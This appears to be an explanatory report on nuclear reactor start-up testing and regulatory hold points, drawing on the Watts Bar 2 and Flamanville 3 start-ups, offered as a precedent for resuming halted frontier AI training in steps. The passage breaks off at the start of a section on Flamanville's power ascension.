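# Nuclear reactor start-up testing and regulatory hold points as a precedent for resuming frontier AI training

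## How a reactor is started, and what halting AI training means

In nuclear reactor start-up testing, the operator of a new or rebuilt power reactor brings it to full power in steps. The operator loads the fuel, begins a chain reaction at almost no power, and measures how the core behaves. The operator then raises the power over weeks or months, a stage called power ascension, stopping at set levels to run tests and compare the results with predictions. In some countries the operator may not go above certain levels until the regulator has approved the results. Much of this practice can also apply when an old reactor restarts after a long shutdown.

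OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some AI training in 2026, and each decided for itself to resume. After a wider halt, perhaps one that governments impose, somebody would also have to decide how training begins again. Writers on AI policy often compare AI with nuclear power, but no published proposal appears to apply power ascension testing to AI training. Anyone who wants a stepped restart for AI therefore has to work it out from the record of reactor start-ups, including the failures, and that record is hard to follow without a little physics.

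### The chain reaction and its control

Most power reactors run on uranium. When the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom absorbs a neutron, it usually splits. This fission releases heat and two or three new neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, while others escape from the core or are absorbed without causing fission. *Criticality* (2007), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defines a reactor as critical when the neutrons released by fission exactly match those lost to absorption and escape.

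A working reactor is normally "critical", although the word sounds alarming. A critical reactor can produce a few kilowatts of heat or a few billion watts, because criticality concerns the balance of neutrons, while power depends on how many there are. The Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government nuclear research centre, describes in *Reactor Criticality* an American target of having at least three advanced test reactors critical by July 4, 2026, and adds that criticality is only one milestone on the way to a reactor that can supply power.

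Physicists describe the balance with a multiplication factor, *k*: the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. At *k* = 1 the reactor is critical. Below 1 the chain reaction dies away unless a separate neutron source feeds it, and above 1 it grows. Reactivity expresses the distance from criticality:

$$\rho = \frac{k-1}{k}$$

Reactivity values are small, so engineers measure them in pcm, or hundred-thousandths. A reactor with *k* = 1.001 has a reactivity of about +100 pcm, and one with *k* = 0.99 has a reactivity of about −1,010 pcm.

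Operators change reactivity mainly by moving absorbers. Control rods contain a substance that absorbs neutrons, such as boron or hafnium, so pulling them out raises reactivity and pushing them in lowers it. Many reactors also have boron dissolved in the cooling water, which operators can dilute slowly. In an emergency, all the rods go in within seconds, which is called a trip, or scram. Xenon-135, an unwanted by-product that forms after fission, also absorbs neutrons very strongly. Its quantity keeps changing for many hours after a change in power, so operators may still have to compensate for changing reactivity while the reactor is at a steady power level.

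The US Department of Energy (DOE) teaches its operators that they can control how fast a reactor's power changes because the chain reaction relies on delayed neutrons. Most neutrons from fission are prompt, meaning that they appear at once, but around 0.65% of those from uranium-235 come later, from the decay of the fission fragments. INL notes that some arrive as much as a few minutes afterwards. Suppose that an operator adds 100 pcm to a critical reactor, and that a new generation of neutrons follows the last every ten-thousandth of a second. If every neutron were prompt, the population would grow by 0.1% ten thousand times in a second, and power would rise more than twenty-thousandfold in that time. With delayed neutrons, the same 100 pcm gives a reactor period of about a minute. The DOE's *Reactor Kinetics Summary* defines the period as the time in which power changes by a factor of *e*,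 about 2.7.

That protection ends if reactivity rises above the share of delayed neutrons, about 650 pcm for uranium-235, because prompt neutrons can then sustain the chain reaction alone. The reactor is then prompt critical, and its power can multiply faster than any control rod can move.

Rising fuel temperature also slows the chain reaction, without any action by an operator. As fuel heats up, the uranium-238 that makes up most of it absorbs more neutrons and leaves fewer for fission. The NRC's *Full-Text Glossary* lists this effect as the Doppler coefficient, the change in reactivity per degree of change in fuel temperature. Water temperature and steam bubbles, or voids, in the water also affect reactivity. The sum of the three effects is the power coefficient. When it is negative, a rise in power tends to reduce reactivity, which limits the rise. The coefficient's sign and size depend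 on the core's design and current condition, and in some designs steam bubbles add reactivity, so designers calculate the coefficient beforehand and operators check it.

### From an empty vessel to full power

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which issues international nuclear safety standards, describes the generic sequence for commissioning a plant, or taking it from construction to operation, in *Commissioning for Nuclear Power Plants* (SSG-28, 2014). The guide draws on practice in many countries and makes recommendations, which each country can choose whether to write into law. Its main division is between non-nuclear tests, done before any fuel is in the reactor vessel, and nuclear tests, done afterwards.

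Before loading fuel into the core, staff test components one at a time and then together, first cold and then hot. They flush pipes, pressurise the cooling circuits and check the instruments. For the hot tests, they bring the reactor to operating temperature without nuclear heat by running the main coolant pumps, which warm the water as they drive it round a closed loop. The IAEA's *Commissioning Guidelines for Nuclear Power Plants* (2018) explains that these tests show for the first time how the cooling circuit works together with the auxiliary systems and the turbine. The crew can also practise its operating procedures before the reactor contains any fission products that a mistake could release.

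The next step is fuel loading, which both the operator and the regulator authorise. Staff calculate in advance how close to criticality the core should be as it grows, then place each fuel assembly according to a plan while instruments count neutrons. If the measurements differ from the prediction, the IAEA recommends that staff stop loading until they have found and reviewed the reason and taken any corrective action needed.

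With the core loaded but still subcritical, the crew tests coolant flow and the rods, and then begins the approach to first criticality. In a subcritical core with a steady neutron source, the neutron population is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − *k*). At *k* = 0.90 the core multiplies the source tenfold, at 0.95 twentyfold and at 0.99 a hundredfold. As the crew withdraws absorbers, it can plot the inverse of the count rate and extend the curve to zero to forecast the point at which the reactor will become critical. It can correct this forecast after every step.

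IAEA practice at this point is deliberately slow. Operators add reactivity in smaller and smaller steps as they approach criticality, and they set the automatic shutdown to trigger at a much lower power than in normal service. If reactivity changes unexpectedly, they are to shut the reactor down immediately, even if nothing has broken and no safety limit is near, and not proceed until they understand why.

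Low-power physics tests begin once the reactor first reaches criticality. The crew runs them at the lowest power that gives stable readings, to check whether the core has the properties its designers calculated, such as how much reactivity the rods control and how reactivity changes as the water warms. Before power is raised further, the IAEA wants assurance that the measured values do not differ significantly from those in the safety analysis report, in which the operator shows that the plant can withstand the faults and accidents its designers considered. If they do differ significantly, the report's accident calculations do not apply to the real core.

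The crew then raises the reactor's power in steps, a stage called power ascension. The IAEA gives 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100% of full power as typical steps, though projects choose their own. An American reactor in Tennessee paused at 30, 50 and 75%, according to Power Magazine's *Watts Bar Unit 2 Nuclear Plant Completes Power Ascension Testing*. The machinery determines some of the levels. At the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates, tests that need a connection to the electricity grid have to wait until about 15% of reactor power, when there is enough steam to spin the turbine at its proper speed, according to the operator's account in ENEC's *Plant Operations*. At the various levels, the crew takes steady readings and also disturbs the plant on purpose, by tripping the reactor or cutting the electrical load that the generator supplies, and records whether the plant settles as predicted.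 A review of the full-power tests then confirms the operating limits or adds new ones.

Each test has an acceptance criterion, a range that the operator fixes in the written procedure beforehand, with allowance for measurement error. After each stage, a review decides whether the programme may continue, whether later stages need to change, and how any incomplete or omitted test affects safety. The IAEA also asks for a list of any criteria that the plant cannot meet and that will have to change, and a process to review and authorise each change. This requirement is important because an operator could otherwise pass any test by quietly widening the range after seeing the result.

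### Why operators step the power

Power is a more useful variable to raise gradually than others such as temperature, pressure or hours of running, because so much else depends on it. It sets the rate of fission and the amount of heat that the cooling system must carry away. Raising power also heats the fuel, which causes temperature feedback that reduces reactivity. In a typical pressurised water reactor, this feedback removes more than 1,000 pcm of reactivity between zero and full power, and low-power tests can measure only the beginning of it. Instruments also track power continuously, and the operator can lower it within minutes if a test goes badly.

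A reactor's power also affects how much harm a failure can do. Fission leaves radioactive fragments, called fission products, in the fuel, and an accident might release them. The NRC observes in *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) that staff can correct design and construction faults more easily if they find them before the reactor has produced much power, and so before many fission products have built up. Repair crews can enter a plant more easily when it is less irradiated.

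The fragments go on decaying after the chain reaction has stopped, and the heat they give off is decay heat. No control rod can turn it off. Just after shutdown it amounts to about 6.5% of the power at which the reactor had been running. A reactor rated at 3,411 megawatts of heat, a common size for large American plants, therefore gives off

$$0.065 \times 3{,}411 \approx 220\ \text{MW}$$

immediately after a trip from full power. If the same reactor had been running at 5% of full power, or about 171 MW, the figure would be

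$$0.065 \times 0.05 \times 3{,}411 \approx 11\ \text{MW}.$$

The heat falls quickly at first and then slowly. With rounded textbook fractions for a reactor that has run for a long time at a constant level, the two cases compare like this:

| Time after shutdown | Share of earlier power | After running at 100% | After running at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moments | 6.5% | about 220 MW | about 11 MW |
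| One hour | 1.5% | about 51 MW | about 2.6 MW |
| One day | 0.4% | about 14 MW | about 0.7 MW |

At 220 MW, the heat boils away roughly 350 tonnes an hour of water already at boiling point, compared with about 18 tonnes at 11 MW. Losing all cooling would be serious in either case, but at 11 MW a crew has far longer to find the fault, and much smaller pumps would be enough. The advantage of early testing is even greater than these figures suggest, because a reactor in its first weeks has not run long enough to build up the longer-lived fragments.

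Mistakes are thus less dangerous at low power, and low-power tests also help predict how the reactor will behave at higher power. Without that information, the tests would be safe but nearly useless. Some faults still appear only at high steam flow or high temperature, so the tests continue all the way to 100%. Under an NRC rule on the order of tests, plant safety should never depend entirely on untested equipment. The systems that would protect the plant if a test at 50% power failed must therefore be tested first.

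### Plateaus and regulatory hold points

A plateau is a power level at which the operator stops to run and review tests. A regulatory hold point is a step that the operator may not pass without the regulator's approval, though it can look identical to a plateau from the control room, with the same power on the display and the same tests under way.

Regulatory hold points are easy to confuse with ordinary plateaus, partly because the industry also uses "hold point" more loosely. The IAEA recommends that operators set their own hold points, and describes the regulator's role separately. In some countries the regulator approves the commissioning programme and sets points at which it will inspect the plant and assess test results. The operator then needs the regulator's agreement, or in some places its formal approval, to continue. These points usually come at fuel loading, first criticality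 and power ascension. In other countries the regulator may inspect the plant, witness tests and read the reports without having a veto over each increase in power. It still has plenty of influence and can normally order a shutdown, but the operator can raise power from an ordinary plateau unless the regulator intervenes, whereas at a regulatory hold point it must wait for the regulator to agree.

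A reactor of 3,411 MW thermal generates about 1,150 MW of electricity. At an illustrative price of $50 per megawatt-hour, it earns about $1.4 million a day at full power and nothing while it waits at zero power. An operator that decides for itself when to leave each power plateau has to weigh an odd test result against that lost revenue, usually on a project that is already late. Many operators do this conscientiously. They also know the plant better than any outsider, which is a good argument for leaving the decision to them, and a regulator without enough qualified staff could add months of delay and catch few problems.

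The NRC wants power ascension to be both orderly and quick, because failure to finish within a reasonable time may point to weaknesses in the operator or to basic design problems.

### Halting and resuming AI training

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how a model responds to an input. Training adjusts these weights. Developers usually first train the model to predict enormous amounts of text and other data, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens behaviour that scored well. A frontier training run is the training of a model at least as capable as the strongest existing ones. Its size is commonly given as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used. For a standard language model, a rule of thumb puts the compute for the first phase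 at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model processes. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for this phase.

Developers use evaluations to test what a model can do or how it behaves. One evaluation might test whether the model can break into a computer network, and another whether it follows its instructions when breaking them would help it finish a task. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a stated activity is acceptably safe. That evidence can include evaluation results and a description of the computer systems that confine the model. The reactor operator's safety analysis report serves a similar purpose.

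A halt is a stop to frontier training, whether a developer chooses it or a law or agreement imposes it. Unless the terms of the halt forbid it, people may go on using existing models, and developers may go on testing them or training smaller ones. The simplest way to end a halt is to set a date or make an announcement after which everyone resumes at full scale, which for a reactor would be a jump from cold shutdown to 100% power. Training could instead resume in steps. Whoever designs the steps would have to choose which quantity to raise and by how much at a time, what to measure at each level and which predictions to compare the results with, and whether anyone besides the developer can refuse the next increase.

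## Watts Bar 2: the American start-up test programme

At Watts Bar 2, a Tennessee reactor that started up in 2016, the plant manager decided when power could rise from one test plateau to the next. The manager worked for the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the government-owned utility that runs the plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had inspectors there, but it had made its main decision when it issued the operating licence, seven months before the reactor first became critical. Most of the NRC's formal power to refuse comes before the first fuel is loaded. After that, it relies on an agreed list of tests, binding operating limits and inspection.

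TVA applied in May 1971 for permission to build two units at Watts Bar, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report Related to the Operation of Watts Bar Nuclear Plant* (2015). Nuclear Engineering International reports that TVA suspended construction of unit 2 when it was about 55% complete, kept it in that state from 1985, decided in 2007 to finish it, and spent $4.7 billion doing so. Unit 2 became the first new commercial power reactor to join the American grid in more than two decades.

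Before issuing the licence, the NRC had to make the findings listed in a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.57. Its staff reported on 560 inspection items in 64 reports over eight years. Twenty-one items were still partly open at the end, and the staff explained why each did not affect the decision. TVA received a 40-year licence on October 22, 2015. It could then load fuel and go to full power without a fresh approval at each plateau, as long as it complied with the licence and the accompanying technical specifications, which set binding operating limits. By contrast, the NRC limited some licences at Seabrook and Shoreham to 5% power, and the French regulator required approvals at 25% and 80% power for Flamanville 3.

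### Fuel loading and the first chain reaction

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) divided its programme into seven sequences, according to its *Initial Startup Report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016): fuel loading, tests of the loaded but subcritical core, first criticality with the low-power tests, and one sequence each for 30, 50, 75 and 100% power. TVA based them on the 1978 revision of Regulatory Guide 1.68, in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the start-up tests it considers acceptable. The current revision dates from 2013, and NRC staff found no fault with its technical content when they reviewed it ten years later. The guide is not binding, and an operator may propose other methods. But the operator must describe its test plans in the safety analysis report, and inspectors check whether it follows them.

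Crews moved the first of 193 fuel assemblies into the reactor at 20:49 on December 4, 2015, and finished loading at 02:10 on December 8. Trouble with the refuelling machine stopped work on the first morning. Before moving more fuel, the crew ran a test intended for long delays to confirm that the neutron detectors still responded. Then somebody noticed debris on the bottom of the fourth assembly. The crew removed it and got the approvals needed to continue, but found debris on another assembly the next day.

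Another five and a half months passed before the first chain reaction. The crew heated the plant in stages from 121°C to 292°C, checking at several temperatures that the pipes expanded as expected. They had to cool the plant again to repair a leaking valve, and later to repair a back-up feedwater pump and replace a failed temperature sensor.

The crew also dropped the control rods and timed their fall, because a reactor trip depends on the rods falling quickly. Under the guide, the operator should repeat the drop several times for any rod whose time is outside two standard deviations of the results for all the rods. Two rods at Watts Bar had times outside this limit, and after three more drops TVA recorded that they met the acceptance criterion. The limit flags about one healthy rod in twenty by chance, so a single miss is weak evidence of a fault, and repeating the drop takes little effort.

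Before first criticality, the NRC asks the operator to predict the boron concentration and rod positions at which the reactor will become critical, and to decide what the crew will do if the actual values differ. It also asks for a reactor period of at least about 30 seconds, so power grows at most about sevenfold in a minute. Watts Bar 2 became critical at 02:16 on May 23, 2016.

### Comparing the core with its predictions

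Operators normally run the low-power tests below 5% of full power. The boron concentration at criticality is the broadest check on the core calculations. If the core is more reactive than its designers calculated, the water needs more boron to hold *k* at 1, and a chemist can measure the extra boron in a sample. At an illustrative 8 pcm for each part per million of boron, a discrepancy of 30 parts per million means the calculated reactivity was wrong by 240 pcm.

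The crew measures the temperature coefficient by letting the water warm or cool by a few degrees and recording how reactivity changes. At near-zero power the fuel and the water change temperature together, so the measurement combines their effects. If cooling both by 3°C adds 12 pcm, the combined coefficient is −4 pcm per degree. Engineers then subtract the fuel's calculated contribution, perhaps −3, which leaves −1 for the water. The water's coefficient affects how the plant behaves if, for example, a broken steam pipe suddenly cools the reactor.

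Control rods move in groups called banks, and the worth of a bank is the reactivity it removes when fully inserted. A reactivity computer calculates this from the changing neutron signal. American operators have an industry standard for physics tests after refuelling, ANSI/ANS-19.6.1, but the figures in the following example are only illustrative. Suppose designers predict 1,000 pcm for one bank and the operator accepts measurements within 15% of that, from 850 to 1,150 pcm. A measurement of 920 pcm, 8% below the prediction, would pass, while one of 820 pcm, 18% below, would fail.

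The missing 180 pcm may not be dangerous in itself, but the operator needs to know whether one bank is weak or all of them are. The NRC wants the operator to confirm that the rods can shut the reactor down with an adequate margin even if the strongest one sticks outside the core. Suppose this requires 4,000 pcm from the remaining rods and designers predicted 5,000. If only the measured bank is weak, the rods still provide 4,820 pcm. If every bank is 18% weak, they provide 4,100, only 100 more than required. The crew would therefore look for a measurement error, compare other banks and perhaps check the fuel loading before anyone considered raising power.

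The guide also includes a test that maps the neutron flux, or the density of neutrons moving through different parts of the core. The map can reveal a fuel assembly in the wrong place. Operators may run this test at higher power if their instruments are not sensitive enough at lower power.

Three months before Watts Bar 2 started up, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, TVA and the reactor's designer, Westinghouse, used a set of simulation programs called VERA to predict the start-up. *Watts Bar Unit 2 Startup Results with VERA* reports that the predicted criticality and physics values came very close to those later measured. The developers were assessing their own software, but they made their predictions before the reactor started and could not adjust them to fit the results, which makes the match stronger evidence that the software was accurate.

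The NRC gives a similar reason for using realistic predictions in tests at power. Accident studies deliberately assume unfavourable values, such as slow pumps or weak rods. An engineer who used those values to predict a test result would expect a worse response than the plant should give, and might mistake a faulty response for a good one. The NRC therefore asks for predictions based on the plant's expected condition. It also tells operators not to run tests that they have not analysed or that fall outside the assumptions of the accident studies.

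TVA recorded that the low-power physics tests met all their criteria on the day of first criticality. Its review group approved the sequence a day later, and the reactor passed 5% power early on May 25.

### What the crew tests at each plateau

The NRC recommends major testing at about 25, 50, 75 and 100% of full power, and gives approximate levels for individual tests. These are some of the main ones for a pressurised water reactor:

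| Share of full power | Test |
|---|---|
| 10–20% | Loss of the turbine generator together with all outside electricity |
| 25, 50, 75 and 100% | Power coefficient, distribution of power in the core, heat balance, instrument calibration, control systems and swings in electrical load |
| 50% | Behaviour of the core with one strong control rod fully inserted |
| 50% and 90% | Loss of feedwater heating, which sends colder water to the steam generators |
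| 75–85% | Control of shifts in power caused by xenon |
| 100% | Turbine trip, loss of the full electrical load, and closure of all the main steam isolation valves |

Several of these tests repeat the same measurement at each power level because power can affect the result. Others, such as the turbine trip test, need only one level. In that test, valves suddenly cut off steam to the turbine, so the reactor's heat must go elsewhere. This is most demanding at full power.

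The heat balance tells the crew what the reactor's power actually is. Detectors outside the reactor vessel count escaping neutrons, which respond quickly to changes but do not measure heat directly. Engineers calculate the heat from the flow of water into the steam generators, *m*, and the energy that each kilogram gains there:

$$Q = m\,(h_{\text{steam}} - h_{\text{feedwater}})$$

With a flow of 1,900 kg a second and a heat gain of 1.8 MJ per kilogram, the thermal power *Q* is about 3,420 MW. The crew then adjusts the neutron detectors to match this figure. If the flow meter reads 2% too low, the calculated power is also about 2% too low, and a crew that thinks the reactor is at 100% would be running it above its limit. TVA calibrated its steam and feedwater flow instruments at all four main plateaus.

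Crews also have to know what the next level will do to the fuel. Each metre of fuel rod gives off a certain amount of heat, and some places get much hotter than the average. The ratio between the hottest place and the average is the peaking factor. Take an average of 18 kW per metre at full power, a measured peaking factor of 2.1 and a limit of 45 kW per metre, all illustrative. At a fraction *P* of full power, the peak is

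$$q_{\text{peak}} = P \times 18 \times 2.1.$$

If the shape of the power distribution does not change, this gives 18.9 kW per metre at 50% power, 28.4 at 75% and 37.8 at 100%. The crew takes the measurement at 50%.

The NRC asks operators to assess conditions above the next power plateau before they raise power to it. The crew first resets the automatic trip for high neutron flux to no more than 20% above that plateau, or lower if the technical specifications require it. Engineers then project the peak heat rate at that trip setting, because a fault could raise power that far before the rods drop. They also project the margin against a film of steam forming on the fuel, which would insulate it from the cooling water.

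Counting the 20% as points of full power, the trip for a 75% plateau could be at 95%. The trip for full power is taken to be at 109%. The effect of a worse measurement then looks like this:

| Power | Peak heat rate, factor 2.1 | Peak heat rate, factor 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, measured | 18.9 kW/m | 21.6 kW/m |
| 75%, next plateau | 28.4 kW/m | 32.4 kW/m |
| 95%, trip for that plateau | 35.9 kW/m | 41.0 kW/m |
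| 100%, full power | 37.8 kW/m | 43.2 kW/m |
| 109%, trip at full power | 41.2 kW/m | 47.1 kW/m |

With a peaking factor of 2.4, the fuel at 50% power is still below half the 45 kW limit, and the display would show no sign of a problem. The projected value is acceptable at 75% power but exceeds the limit at the trip setting for full power. The operator could therefore continue to 75% and measure again, but not go to 100% unless the result improved or engineers found another way to restore the margin. The power distribution changes as fuel warms and xenon builds up, so the crew measures it at each plateau rather than relying on a single extrapolation from low power.

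### The ascent, the fire and the last test

The low-power tests had gone well. On May 27, with the reactor at 13 to 14% power, the crew spun the turbine for the first time in preparation for connecting the generator to the grid, but they stopped when they heard an unexpected noise. A second attempt that evening produced much the same noise, so TVA manually tripped the reactor early the next day and repaired the turbine.

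World Nuclear News' *Watts Bar 2 completes power ascension testing* dates the first grid connection to June 3. Over the following days, TVA twice tripped the turbine by hand because of steam leaks the crew could not isolate. On another attempt, a valve controlling steam to the turbine failed open 47 minutes after the generator was connected. Steam pressure fell, the reactor tripped automatically, and the emergency injection system started. The crew stabilised the plant, repaired the valve and started again.

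TVA completed the 30% plateau on June 16, the 50% plateau on July 16 and the 75% plateau on July 29. TVA also lists a 90% plateau, completed on August 29, although that level had no separate test sequence. The programme covered more than 40 tests. Before the tests, TVA had practised many of the procedures on a simulator and checked other plants' reports for problems likely to recur.

On August 30, the day after TVA finished the 90% plateau, a transformer in the switchyard caught fire, and Watts Bar 2 shut down automatically, as designed. The fire did not damage the unit's systems, but testing stopped while TVA replaced the transformer. The reactor returned to the grid on September 26.

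In the final test, on September 30, the crew suddenly cut the electrical load by 50% from full power. The turbine then needed much less steam, but the reactor was still producing heat at its earlier rate. In a test like this, bypass valves send the excess steam around the turbine to the condenser, and control rods move in to lower reactor power. A valve that opens too slowly, or a controller that overcorrects, can trip the reactor. TVA recorded generator output, reactor power, rod position, the signal to the bypass valves, the temperature and pressure of the reactor's cooling water, and water levels in all four steam generators. Power Magazine reported that the unit returned safely to full power.

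TVA says it completed the whole programme on October 6, four and a half months after first criticality. The NRC says operators have typically allowed at least about three months for initial start-up testing, and it wants them to justify any much shorter schedule. Commercial operation began on October 19, after a required run of at least 20 days at full power. The start-up came more than three months later than TVA had budgeted a year earlier, according to the Chattanooga Times Free Press' *Watts Bar power ascension tests completed*.

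Those delays are evidence that an operator can stop itself. TVA gave up grid connection because of a noise, even though the project was already late. But a strange noise or a steam leak is an easy reason to stop, because everyone can agree that something is wrong. The low-power physics results all met their criteria, so TVA did not have to choose between keeping to its schedule and investigating a doubtful measurement of the core.

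### When a result falls outside its range

TVA used two kinds of criteria. An acceptance criterion covered safety-related performance, and missing it raised a safety issue that could stop testing. A review criterion helped identify possible errors in a measurement or in the design. Missing it required a written report, but power could continue to rise while engineers resolved the difference. In the example of the rod bank at 820 pcm, the consequences would depend on whether the operator had made the 15% range an acceptance criterion or a review criterion.

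Some test failures led to repairs. The pipework at one feedwater pump vibrated more than its acceptance criterion allowed. Engineers found a loose pipe hanger, the crew adjusted it, and the pipework passed the retest.

In other cases, TVA or Westinghouse accepted the result or changed the criterion. In one test, twelve control rod drives drew more current than the procedure's limit of 19.7 amperes. Westinghouse had already accepted values up to 20.0, and it assessed and approved the two drives that exceeded this. The system that displays control rod positions failed two parts of its test. TVA and Westinghouse replaced the criterion with one that required each indicator to follow the movement of its group, changed the safety analysis report to match, and then recorded a pass. TVA argued that the new criterion matched the manufacturer's experience and that of Watts Bar 1. Two or three days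 before first criticality, TVA also began a formal change to the response-time criterion for a replacement temperature sensor so that the plant could move on to start-up.

Such changes can be proper. Engineers sometimes write a criterion too tightly, or copy it from equipment that works differently, and often find out during a first test. TVA documented its changes, and under 10 CFR 50.59 an American operator has to assess whether a change needs the NRC's approval first. Still, each of these changes let a failed result pass, and the company that designed the reactor was involved in several of them. A reader who saw only the final statement that all criteria had been met would not know this. The useful part of the record is the original range, the result, the new range, and the reason for the change, taken together.

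### Who can stop the next increase

A Test Review Group examined the results after each major test sequence at Watts Bar 2. Its members came from plant operations, reactor engineering, site engineering, the Tennessee Valley Authority's (TVA's) nuclear fuel staff, the power ascension test team and Westinghouse. The manager who ran the tests also chaired the group. The group checked that crews had completed the required tests, met the acceptance criteria and dealt with deficiencies, then advised the plant manager, who approved the move to the next plateau. TVA does not list a Nuclear Regulatory Commission representative in the group.

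The programme follows Regulatory Guide 1.68 quite closely. The NRC asks operators to set hold points at about 25, 50 and 75% power at least. At each one, people chosen by the operator, not the NRC, evaluate and approve the results. The operator should also let the NRC see its start-up procedures about 60 days before fuel loading, but the agency states that examining a procedure does not mean approving it.

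The NRC's *Power Level Plateau Data Review* (1980) instructs inspectors at a 25% plateau to check that the operator has finished the tests, resolved any anomalies and put in place the operating limits for the next level. They must confirm that the operator has extrapolated the results and compared them with predicted performance. They must also check that the operator has judged it "reasonable and prudent" to continue to at least the next plateau, and look at the evidence behind that judgement. If the operator wants to leave out a required test altogether, the inspector must look for documented authorisation from the NRC's head office.

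The NRC's *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant Unit 2 Construction* (2016) reports that inspectors watched three tests between August and October 2016: a load swing, the large load reduction, and a shutdown from outside the control room. They also evaluated the results of many others. For the core power distribution test, they read the original copy the crew had filled in, checked a quarter of the data sheets, and reviewed every procedural change to make sure it had not altered the purpose of the test. They reported no findings, the NRC's term for identified deficiencies.

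That clean result suggests that TVA followed its programme carefully. It is weaker evidence that an independent reviewer would have set the same criteria or accepted the same changes to them. TVA sent its full start-up report to the NRC on November 10, three weeks after commercial operation began, so the report could not have been a condition for reaching full power, though inspectors had seen much of the material by then.

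By this stage the NRC has already reviewed the design, the accident studies and the test programme. If a measured value breaks a limit in the technical specifications, the operator must take the required action without waiting for a meeting, whatever its schedule. The process is weakest when a result breaks no limit but does not make sense, because the operator then decides how long to investigate it.

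### Vogtle 3 and 4 and the newer licence

The operator of Vogtle 3 and 4, two newer reactors in Georgia, used a licensing route in which a combined licence covers both construction and operation. The licence includes inspections, tests and analyses, with acceptance criteria the NRC has approved in advance. Before the operator may load fuel, the NRC must find under 10 CFR 52.103(g) that the criteria have been met. An operator therefore knows much earlier what it will have to prove, and the NRC still has a clear point at which to refuse.

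However, this check cannot cover every requirement. The NRC notes that some important ones can be tested only after fuel loading, including the performance of the fuel and control rods, the closure of steam isolation valves at high flow, and the plant's response to losing its full electrical load. Neither a finding made before fuel loading nor an operating licence like the one for Watts Bar 2 can therefore rest on the results of those tests.

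Both Vogtle units use Westinghouse's AP1000 design, which relies more on natural forces to remove decay heat after an accident. New safety features may need first-of-a-kind tests. Once one plant has completed them successfully, operators of later plants can cite the results to argue that they need not repeat the tests. If an operator uses a prototype plant to prove a new design, the NRC may add conditions on the plant's site, safety features or operation to protect people during the tests.

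The NRC's *AP1000 Startup Test Inspections* (2019) tells inspectors to select at least four start-up tests per unit, review their procedures, watch them and evaluate the results. It allows roughly 80 inspection hours per test. The operator must give inspectors enough notice to attend, but inspectors may not ask the operator to delay a test until they arrive. If a result misses its criterion, the operator may have to change the design, obtain an evaluation from the manufacturer, or restrict how the plant runs. Inspectors then check that the operator has made the correction and done any necessary retest.

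## Flamanville 3: regulator approval at 25% and 80% power

Électricité de France (EDF), the state-owned company that runs France's nuclear plants, needed the French regulator's written agreement before raising Flamanville 3 above 25% of full power, and again before going above 80%. The reactor, on the Normandy coast, is an EPR, a large pressurised water design that supplies about 1,600 MW of electricity. It was the first new reactor to start in France for 25 years. It took 467 days to go from its first chain reaction to full power, and EDF had a request pending for one of the two approvals on 20 of those days.

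The regulator was the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN) until the end of 2024. It then merged with IRSN, the institute that gave it technical advice, and became ASNR.

### Three approvals written into the licence

In June 2021 EDF applied to commission the reactor, and ASN granted the licence on May 7, 2024. Like the licence for Watts Bar 2, it covered fuel loading, testing and normal operation. But ASN added binding rules for the start-up, because France's standing rules on restarting reactors do not cover a first start. *Décision no 2024-DC-0780 de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 7 mai 2024* (2024) required EDF to get ASN's agreement before the first approach to criticality and before any rise above 25% or 80% power. The rules allow for the small swings around those levels that testing normally causes.

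The licence also has a rule on the order of tests, much like the NRC's, and requires the people running each test to know its acceptance criteria before they begin. Until the reactor first reached 100% power, EDF had to report to the regulator at least weekly on progress, notable events and any tests that revealed deviations. It also had to inform the public and a local committee at least monthly. ASN added that duty after consultations that drew 2,219 comments, according to ASN's *Autorisation de mise en service du réacteur EPR de Flamanville (INB 167)*.

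ASN's approval for first criticality could lapse. If a new problem came up after ASN had agreed, EDF had to report it and the repairs it planned. If ASN considered those repairs significant, EDF had to apply again. EDF might also have to reapply later in the programme if it shut the reactor down to correct a fault.

### The first chain reaction and the 25% approval

EDF finished loading the 241 fuel assemblies on May 15, according to ASN, and then ran cold and hot tests with the core still subcritical. Its request for first criticality had to include the test results, any reservations about them, and a list of temporary devices still installed. EDF also had to list every deviation in safety-related equipment that it had not fully corrected, explain why the plant could run with each one, and give a date for correcting it. An internal EDF committee reported separately on whether the results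 were acceptable.

ASN carried out five unannounced inspections before it allowed EDF to start the reactor. EDF's request was dated August 30, and ASN approved it on September 2 (ASN, *Décision no CODEP-CAE-047644*, 2024). The chain reaction began the next day. Nuclear Engineering International (2024) compares this approval to the one that French reactors need before each restart after a maintenance outage, so EDF and ASN had long experience with the process.

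During the autumn, crews tested the core at almost zero power and then at 10%, and used the first steam to test the turbine. They connected the generator to the grid on December 21, 2024.

The 25% hold point was mainly meant to check the calibration of the reactor's protection system, according to ASN's *Principales étapes suivant la mise en service du réacteur EPR de Flamanville*. EDF had to show that the core monitoring and protection system was available and that its settings were conservative. The system combines measurements of the reactor's heat with signals from neutron detectors inside and outside the core. Suppose the heat measurement shows 25% power but the detectors read 24%. If the error stays in proportion, an automatic shutdown set at 109% will not occur until the true power is about 113.5%. At 25%, the crew can find and correct such an error while the reactor is still far from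 its limits.

EDF also had to submit the results of core physics tests, like those at Watts Bar 2, for each level up to 25%. ASNR's *Flamanville EPR* (2025) reports that the regulator also considered its own inspections over the previous months, the safety events EDF had declared, and what EDF had done to correct them.

ASNR gave its approval on January 31, 2025. The two-page formal decision, *Décision n° CODEP-DCN-2025-006997* (2025), gives two substantive reasons: EDF's evidence was satisfactory, and spot checks had found nothing that cast doubt on the reactor's fitness to continue. It does not say which results missed their criteria or whether EDF changed any criteria. TVA's start-up report on Watts Bar 2 provides much more of this information.

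### Approved in January, crossed in April

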